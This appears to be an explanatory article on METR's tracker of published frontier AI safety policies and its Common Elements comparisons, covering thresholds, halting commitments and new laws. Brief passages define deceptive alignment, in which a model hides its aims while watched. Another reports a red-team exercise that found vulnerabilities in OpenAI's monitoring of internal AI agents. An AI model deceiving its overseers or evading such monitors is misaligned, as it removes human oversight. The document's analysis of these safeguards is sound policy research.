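# METR's tracker of frontier AI safety policies and its comparisons of them

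## What are frontier AI safety policies, and why did METR begin to collect them?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its tracker is a public web page that collects the safety policies leading AI companies have published. METR also compares those policies in a report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which appeared in four editions between August 2024 and December 2025.

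A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" here means at or beyond the level of the most advanced models in existence. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents deal with harm on the scale of a pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure, and leave everyday faults such as biased or false answers to other rules.

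### How such a policy works

The usual example is a biological weapon, which few people have the expertise to make. A language model might supply that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that set out the general idea, discusses what a careful developer would do in this case.

The developer first writes down a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough. Ideally, it does this before it has built a model that capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes several of these thresholds. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, who wants to create a known biological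 or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, set its threshold at significant help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

The developer then runs tests, called evaluations. Biologists help write questions, and the developer compares the model's answers with those of experts. Uplift trials measure how much a novice gains from having the model. The result has to be compared with a baseline, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the danger.

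If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must put two kinds of protection, or mitigations, in place. First, the model must very reliably refuse to help with such weapons, and the developer may add monitoring and restrictions on who can use it. Second, the developer must guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Chris Painter, 2025) describes these as protecting a front door and a back door. Many companies grade their protection of the weights on a scale from the research institute RAND, whose third level should keep out criminal hacking groups and whose higher levels should hold off states.

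If the protections are not ready, the work halts. In METR's 2023 version, what must stop depends on which protection is missing. A developer without reliable refusals may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. One without adequate security must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security is adequate. A developer that has both protections may keep the model on the market. METR wanted to allow this because the same abilities are likely to be useful in medicine.

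METR offered all this as an illustration and a best guess. Its second example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. METR again considered tight control of the weights essential. For more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research and thereby sharply accelerating it, METR thought adequate protections might require advances in basic science. In that case, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

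The post also listed what a good policy should contain:

- limits, the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs
- a response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company is keeping its word

METR's later comparisons use much of this list in their headings, so they organize the companies' policies by a template that METR largely wrote itself.

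### Where the idea came from

METR was called ARC Evals when it formulated the idea. It was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and it took its present name in December 2023 when it became independent. Painter dates the first formulation to early 2023 and describes it as METR's work, with input from advisers including Christiano. In the 2023 post, ARC Evals gave Christiano more credit, for "much of the intellectual content and design", and thanked Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

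The first company policy came out a week before that post. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* gives the date as 19 September 2023 and highlights the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its capabilities exceed its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic also supported METR's claim to have originated the concept, crediting ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework when it announced the policy. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise describe the policy as being in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

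Other developers followed fairly quickly. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. ARC Evals had hoped for roughly this. It had thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months, and that third parties would then improve the policies by comparing, criticising and stress-testing them. METR later took on that third-party role.

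Some early readers worried that the post presented company policies as a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide one. ARC Evals revised the post on 26 October 2023. The revised post states that voluntary commitments will probably not contain the risks adequately, and that ARC Evals does not intend the policies to replace regulation "now or in the future".

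The post also addressed the risk that careful developers would slow down while careless ones did not, leaving the world worse off. ARC Evals proposed an escape clause. A company might in some circumstances continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause keeps the policy usable when developers are competing, but its drawback is that the company itself decides when the condition is met.

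### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do what three had already done by choice. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported on 7 February 2025 that four more had signed before the next summit: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

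In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They will also describe the mitigations they will use to keep risk within those thresholds, including controls on unreleased weights, and the steps they will take if a model reaches or passes one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Further paragraphs cover internal responsibilities and resources, public transparency, and the role of outsiders in checking the work.

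The Seoul commitments resemble METR's scheme but give companies more latitude. ARC Evals had asked for thresholds based on what a model can do. Under the Seoul text, a company may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can tell whether a model has breached them. Each company decides what counts as intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the British press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

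The companies promised to publish a safety framework showing how they had met the commitments before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of the comparison, lists three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that already had detailed policies before Seoul and so had little new to write. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress a few days before the Paris summit, it could point to the framework it had published in December 2023. Most of the other companies had to write a framework from scratch.

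### The tracker and the case for it

METR lists the tracker, a page called "Frontier AI Safety Policies", among its publications under 8 February 2025, just days before that deadline. It describes the page as a list of policies from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The publications list has no earlier entry for the page, though METR may have had a version online before announcing it. The page's original address ended in the initials of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a later version still began with the promises made in Seoul and named the signatories that had not published a policy.

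The next day, 9 February, Painter presented the page at the Paris AI Security Forum, which drew around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers by the organisers' count in *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). Painter, who was then METR's policy director and has since become its president, said that METR was "sort of indexing these policies as they're published". Some had come out within the previous two days, and Painter expected others to follow the next morning.

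Most of the talk was about the policies themselves, and Painter's main argument for them was that they let people act together without first agreeing about the future. Debates about AI safety often stall because people have different intuitions about how soon very powerful systems will arrive. A policy of the form "if the model can do this, we will do that" avoids this dispute. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away, or a fantasy, should have no objection, because they expect that the condition won't be met and the policy will require nothing. If they turn out to be wrong, the company has already worked out its response.

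The argument depends on the tests being accurate enough, as ARC Evals acknowledged when it made the same case in 2023. It admitted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms. By 2025 Painter saw the problem growing. Companies were mostly arguing that their models were safe because they were not capable enough to do the harm, and showing this requires tasks that the model fails. But on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take a human expert about eight hours, models were already doing roughly as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Once models pass every task that testers can devise, the sceptic and the worrier may still accept the same conditional promise but disagree about whether its condition has been met.

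Painter also thought that the policies changed how companies spend money. Without one, managers tend to see model development as essential and safety work as nice to have. With one, they can see that unfinished security work might one day delay the next model, and in Painter's experience they hire accordingly. That hiring starts well before any model reaches a threshold, which is somewhat at odds with the promise to sceptics that the policy will cost them nothing if they are right. The cost may still be modest compared with the benefit of being prepared.

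The reason most relevant to the tracker is that the policies make companies easier to compare. Companies that differ in size, country and business were now answering the same questions about what they feared and what they would do, and Painter called the result a "pseudo-standard" for comparing their safety and security plans. But someone has to make the comparisons, and Painter warned in the same talk that companies might publish long, detailed evaluations that no competent outsider ever read. On the tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR similarly says it hopes that easy access to the documents will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". It adds that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it.

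Painter said that METR directly advises many companies on writing their policies, and its tracker page offers help to other developers and links to example drafts. METR may therefore have helped shape some of the documents it catalogues, which bears on its independence. The advisory work also shows what companies want from a collection of policies. They often ask which specific tests can serve as a proxy for each threshold, and whether a test measures danger beyond what the internet already made possible. Small firms ask whether they can manage the security at all, since a start-up of thirty people might have to take everyone off research to build it. Painter found that companies rarely needed persuading or teaching about security measures, because they have long experience of protecting things like email from foreign states. They mainly wanted to know what other companies had committed to.

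## What does the tracker record, and how has its coverage changed?

METR's tracker is essentially a list of links. Each entry gives a company's name, the title of its policy, a date and a link to the document. If the company has replaced its policy, METR lists the older versions below the current one, each with its own date and link. METR adds no summary or score, so readers have to open a policy to learn what it requires.

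### The twenty signatories in December 2025

At the end of 2025, the page also showed which companies had not published a safety policy. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, and a December copy of the page includes all of them.

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Policy published and later updated | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| Policy published, no update shown | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
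| No policy yet | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung |

The signatories had promised to publish their policies by the Paris summit, but ten months after it, six still had none on the list. These were all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) and one each from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

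METR did not count the documents published by IBM and Samsung among the twelve policies. It wrote that IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", which covered AI running on products such as phones. METR did not explain why it excluded Samsung's document, but presumably it was because the Seoul commitments were not about models small enough to run on a phone.

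With IBM and Samsung left out, 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60 per cent, had kept their promise to publish. Accepting both companies' documents would raise the count to 14, or 70 per cent. The classification also determines which documents METR compares, because the twelve policies on the page are the same twelve it analyzed in the December 2025 edition of its Common Elements report. Including IBM's summary would probably have made the elements METR was looking for seem less common, since, according to METR, the summary contained no framework for severe risks.

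Inclusion among the twelve shows that a company has published the kind of policy METR tracks, but shows little about how safe the company is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their overall safety work, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In METR's December list, xAI had a policy and Mistral had none. DeepSeek did not appear at all, because the list of companies without a policy covered only signatories of the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek had never signed.

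METR stated that listing a document is not an endorsement, and its other links were consistent with that. Besides METR's own reports, the December page linked to a Federation of American Scientists article on the policies' shortcomings, including vague risk thresholds and mitigations that were not cautious enough.

### Version histories and the changes of 2026

By November 2026 the page had the title METR's *Published company policies*, which had previously been a heading within it. Anthropic's entry shows how a version history works. It lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy:

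- v1.0 in September 2023
- v2.0 in October 2024
- v2.1 and v2.2 in March and May 2025
- v3.0 in February 2026
- v3.1 and v3.2, both in April 2026
- v3.3 in May 2026
- v3.4, the current one

Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five in less than five months. The first of these five, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February, and the last, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), on 8 July. The policy's own changelog covers every version since the first, and its dates match the months that METR gives.

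A history like this is useful for judging a company's past decisions, since a company should be judged by the policy it had at the time. Suppose someone wants to check a decision Anthropic made in April 2026. Version 3.0 still applied on April 1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and version 3.2 followed later that month. METR gives only the month for superseded versions, so the reader would have to find the exact day in the documents. METR also doesn't describe what changed between versions, and the version numbers are only a rough guide.

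The page may lag behind companies' policy updates. A copy from June 2026 has version 3.1 at the top of METR's list, although versions 3.2 and 3.3 date from April and May. That copy comes from METR's old web address, which may update later than the main site. Checking with the company is still the safer way to find the policy in force today.

For other companies in 2026, a copy from 20 March survives in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a third-party page whose title misreads the initials of the Seoul commitments. The copy starts directly with the policies, without the introduction about Seoul that the December page had. After Anthropic come these four:

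| Company | Current policy in March 2026 | Earlier versions listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework v2.0, 15 April 2025 | Beta, December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework v3.0, 22 September 2025 | v2.0, February 2025; v1.0, May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 3 February 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 8 February 2025 | None |

METR's links for these companies lead to files on the companies' own servers. If a company deletes an old version, the link stops working, and if it replaces the file at the same address, the link opens a different text. The tracker is therefore a good guide to what companies have published, but a weaker safeguard against a company hiding an earlier promise.

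Some of these entries are now out of date. Meta has issued a second, renamed version of its policy, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, probably after March, when METR still listed the original. OpenAI added a second document in May. METR's list of signatories without a policy can be confirmed only as of December 2025, so the count of 12 in 20 applies to that date.

### How the law changed what there is to track

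In the March copy, Anthropic's entry included its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Its stricter rules apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that each large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its model weights. The developer is then legally bound to follow the framework.

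The law also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and the National Law Review notes that the state's attorney general enforces the penalties. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The fine alone is unlikely to deter them, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might.

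These rules should make a version history easier to keep, because the law now requires large developers to disclose material changes. They also make the history more important, because a version's date now helps establish which promises bound the company.

A company's legally binding document may be different from its well-known one. Anthropic still called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same title as Microsoft's older policy, on 28 May. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties.

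OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps a good deal with its Preparedness Framework. The legal document's middle tier for biological and chemical risk has essentially the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and has not set tiers. The legal document defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

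Anyone comparing companies now has to choose between a company's voluntary policy and the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law requires the company to follow the framework. A promise made only in the voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce, although SB 53 also prohibits some false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies therefore have a reason to put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and to word the framework cautiously. In March, METR listed both of Anthropic's documents under the company's name without marking which one Anthropic could be fined for violating.

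The EU's Code of Practice also leads companies to produce similar documents. The AI Act's safety rules start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Code sets out one way to comply with them. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and provide a changelog with each update, giving the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. The EU expected them to comply from August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

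The Code requires less public disclosure than SB 53. Signatories give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is such a summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. A tracker of published documents can index the summary, but it cannot show whether the full text contains firmer or weaker commitments.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as largely similar to SB 53. The main differences they identify are that companies must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California generally allows, and that their frameworks must be more detailed. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment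 for International Peace, lists how detailed frameworks must be and which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

The laws do not cover every company on METR's list. A start-up such as Magic is unlikely to meet the $500 million revenue threshold, so its policy probably remains voluntary. The list now includes documents with quite different legal force, and a reader has to know the law to tell them apart.

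### The guide for lab staff and the example frameworks

METR published Kodama and Chen's guide for people who work at AI companies on 29 January 2026. The guide summarizes the parts of California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice that staff might have to deal with, such as incident reporting, and warns that it is no substitute for the official texts. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code, the limit is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

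Much of the guide is about employees who want to report their own company. California protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, which can include violating its published safety policy. The guide explains whom they can tell and suggests that they consult a lawyer first. It is a useful companion to the tracker because often only staff can see whether a company is following its policy.

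The two example frameworks are for companies that have yet to write a policy or need to revise one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the position of an imaginary frontier developer. METR based it mainly on the Code of Practice and partly on the Common Elements report, and released it into the public domain so that anyone can reuse the wording. It followed another METR framework with the same title, based on the third draft of the Code, which was available in English, French and Chinese.

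The 2025 example sets thresholds specific enough to test. A model reaches the risk tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the tier for AI research when it can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the pace of researchers' work. Before developing a model that reaches either tier, the imaginary company must secure its weights to the third level of the RAND scale. METR notes in brackets that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the listed mitigations may not be sufficient for them.

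METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lets developers whose models are well behind the best put off a full evaluation programme until they need one. At first the company runs only cheap, standard tests and compares the scores with limits set below what leading models achieved in early 2024. It also checks that it has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these checks, stricter measures apply, including thorough evaluations and a halt to development if the necessary protections are missing. METR leaves the limits blank for the company to fill in. Under the template, a committee approves each change to the framework at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company keeps a changelog with links to previous versions.

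METR says on the tracker that both examples are "illustrative only and do not represent recommendations". The disclaimer is reasonable, given the blanks and bracketed warnings in the examples, but companies may still copy the wording. Because METR drew on existing policies to write the 2025 example, a company that borrows from it will produce a policy resembling the others. If METR then compares that policy with the rest, some of the agreement it finds may come from its own example.

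### What the page leaves out

METR's entries do not show whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether any of its models has crossed a threshold, or whether the required protections were in place on time. Readers have to look for this in what the company publishes about each model, and the policy may still be too vague for them to tell whether the company followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies, found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

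METR examines companies' conduct in separate work. Its *Updates* page entries from October and November 2026 include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. They also cover an exercise at OpenAI in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work takes weeks and depends on access the company grants. The page has no comparable investigation of Naver, G42 or Cohere, whose policies were on METR's December 2025 list with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

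## What do the Common Elements reports compare, and what did they find?

METR's tracker shows which policies exist, and its Common Elements reports compare what is in them. For each element that a policy might contain, METR gives a brief definition, explains why the element matters and quotes the relevant passages from each company's policy. Since March 2025 it has also given a presence count, the number of policies in which it found such a passage.

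Model weight security, which METR defines as the measures a company will take to keep unauthorized people away from its model weights, is a typical case. In December 2025, METR counted eleven of the twelve policies as covering it, having found nothing to quote in Naver's. Anthropic's entry lists detailed criteria, including audits and expert attempts to break in, while Nvidia's is one sentence about limiting access to essential staff and having rigorous protocols. Both count equally because METR has no published rule for how firm or detailed a passage must be.

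### The four editions

In August 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. METR started from the Seoul commitments and found eight themes that all three companies had developed further: threat models, security of model weights, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting, capability elicitation, the timing of evaluations, accountability and policy updates.

The November 2024 edition covered the same companies and elements as the August edition but quoted the policy Anthropic had rewritten in October. It also dropped the August statement that language models gave no substantially better help with biological weapons than a search engine. It reported instead that OpenAI had rated two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as "medium" risk because they could help experts plan known biological threats.

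By March 2025, nine more companies had published policies, and METR checked whether these had the same elements as the first three. It changed "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds" and split the conditions for halting into separate elements for deployment and development, bringing the total to nine elements.

This changed what "common" meant. In 2024 a common element was one that every policy had. From March 2025 it was one that the three earliest policies had, whether or not the newer ones shared it. If the newer policies agree on something that the first three lacked, METR's list doesn't include it. Cohere and Nvidia had the fewest elements in March, with three of the nine each. Cohere's policy is mostly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory results, which METR's list was not designed to cover.

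The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies and nine elements, with new excerpts where a company had revised its policy. METR also added matching clauses from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. It found a clause in the Code for every element but quoted nothing from SB 53 on halting development or capability elicitation.

METR published that edition on 9 December 2025. No later edition appears in METR's list of updates, whose newest entry is dated 5 November 2026.

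### The nine elements and their counts

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to prevent theft of the weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
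| Halting deployment | A commitment not to deploy a model until adequate protections are ready | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model until they are ready | 7 | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | A timetable for testing before, during or after deployment | 9 | 9 |
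| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight of how the company carries out its policy | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | An intention to revise the policy over time | 12 | 12 |

The intention to update the policy is the only element that appears in all twelve policies in both editions, and it is an easy promise to make. Naver, for example, simply says that it will keep updating its framework as AI changes.

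Capability elicitation is the rarest element in the December report. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and a user may later find a prompt that gets the answer. Careful testers therefore train the refusals away, give the model tools and improve their prompts before they conclude that it lacks an ability. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds, but METR found no passage on elicitation in either policy. Either company could therefore miss a model that had crossed its threshold, even if the threshold was sensible.

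Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements in both editions. Having all nine doesn't make their policies equally demanding. G42, for example, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another organization's model that testers have cleared. This shortcut is reasonable for a company behind the frontier, but Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly rely on it. Comparing quality requires a different method. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses 65 weighted criteria.

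### Which dangers the companies cover

In March 2025 METR also listed the threats that each company's policy covers. Counting the companies for each threat gives the following:

| Threat | Number of policies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
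| Autonomous replication | 2 | Magic, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, in general terms | 2 | Naver, xAI |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |
| Deceptive alignment | 1 | Google DeepMind |

Cohere also names malware, and counting that as cyberattacks would bring the number of companies that cover them to ten. Deceptive alignment is when a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but secretly pursues its own. Most of the companies were thus planning for people who misuse a model, and few for a model that acts against its developers.

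The list had changed somewhat by December. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation, and OpenAI had moved autonomous replication from the risks it tracks to a list of areas that need more research.

Companies that name the same threat may set very different thresholds for it. For automated AI research, Anthropic's lower threshold in version 2.2 of its policy was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that would help its researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Amazon's was a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the work of building and deploying dangerous frontier models. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold well before it came near Amazon's.

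The thresholds for cyberattacks differ just as much. Magic's includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. In the December excerpts, xAI has no cyber threshold and relies on its models' basic refusals, because outside tests had found the models less capable than a human professional. Anthropic has not set a threshold either, and says that the ability needs more investigation.

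### Why the counts went up

Across all nine elements, METR found 84 of a possible 108 entries in March and 89 in December. Six entries were new and one had gone:

- Cohere gained deployment mitigations.
- Nvidia gained halting development and accountability.
- Meta gained evaluation frequency.
- xAI gained halting deployment and accountability, and lost evaluation frequency.

The total for evaluation frequency stayed at nine only because Meta replaced xAI.

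The changes for xAI came from its rewritten policy. The March edition quotes a draft in which some thresholds were still written as "X%", with a suggested figure in brackets. By December, xAI had a finished version with the numbers filled in.

The four entries for Cohere, Nvidia and Meta need another explanation, because in December 2025 METR's tracker showed no update to any of the three companies' policies. Where METR quotes the same passages from these policies in the March and December editions, the wording and page numbers match. In both editions, METR quotes Meta calling its document a first iteration and Cohere calling its own the first published version.

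Most likely, the three texts had not changed and METR read them differently the second time. It now counted a row in a Cohere table that lists filters and human review, and Meta's account of testing an early version of a model. For Nvidia, it counted a description of how teams share responsibility for risk and a mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

Some of these second readings look like corrections. Cohere's filters are deployment mitigations, and METR could have counted them in March. Counting Nvidia's pause is more doubtful, because Nvidia does not say in the quoted sentence what would make one necessary. METR warns in a note to the December edition that it may have overlooked relevant elements. Four of the net five added entries come from policies with no recorded revision, so the rise is poor evidence that companies were promising more.

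A company can also weaken a promise without changing the counts. OpenAI had every element in both editions, although it replaced its framework in between. Under accountability, the March edition quotes a commitment to have independent third parties audit OpenAI's evaluations. In the December excerpt, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants it and if they are "available and feasible". Under evaluation frequency, OpenAI had promised to test again whenever effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, more than doubled. The December excerpt has no such figure. These changes are visible in the excerpts but not in the table.

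### What counts as a promise to halt

Differences in strength matter most for halting deployment, because a company might have to give up a product. Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI each add one to the December count of nine.

Microsoft makes the clearest promise of the three. If it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its mitigations catch up. Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient.

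xAI gives numerical criteria for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. These numbers are easier to check than Microsoft's promise. But a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would pass, and xAI only implies that it would hold back a model that failed.

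METR quotes OpenAI's decision procedure, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough and can recommend better ones or different conditions for deployment. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or an appointee) then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The procedure doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping under any particular condition. In March METR had quoted a much firmer rule from OpenAI's earlier framework, which allowed deployment only if a model's risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower. The newer framework is firmer about development than about deployment, committing OpenAI to halt further work at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

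Google DeepMind's entry is also weak. In March it said its response to a model with insufficient mitigations "may involve" putting deployment on hold. In December METR quoted examples of when Google DeepMind would consider a risk acceptable, and these leave the company a good deal of discretion.

A stricter reader might count a policy only if the company says outright that it will withhold or restrict a model that lacks adequate protections. That would leave six policies instead of nine, those of Anthropic, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

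METR could fairly reply that it calls the December edition "descriptive, not prescriptive" and that it stressed in March that each policy is unique and takes its own approach to risk. It also prints the passages, so readers can apply a stricter test themselves.

However, METR goes further in its December conclusion, writing that the frameworks commit companies to halting development, deployment or both if their protections fall short of predefined standards. This is too strong for Cohere's policy, in which METR found neither commitment, and for OpenAI's rule on deployment.

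### How Anthropic's policy changed after the December edition

The December edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. At the time, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

METR's excerpts show what Anthropic planned to do if it could not immediately put in place the safeguards a model required under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. It would first look for quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If these failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also compare models still in training with the one that needed ASL-3 security. If a new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until it had put that security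 in place and established that the security was sufficient.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2.2 kept the main elements of the first, including its commitment to pause. Eleven weeks after METR published its comparison, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0.

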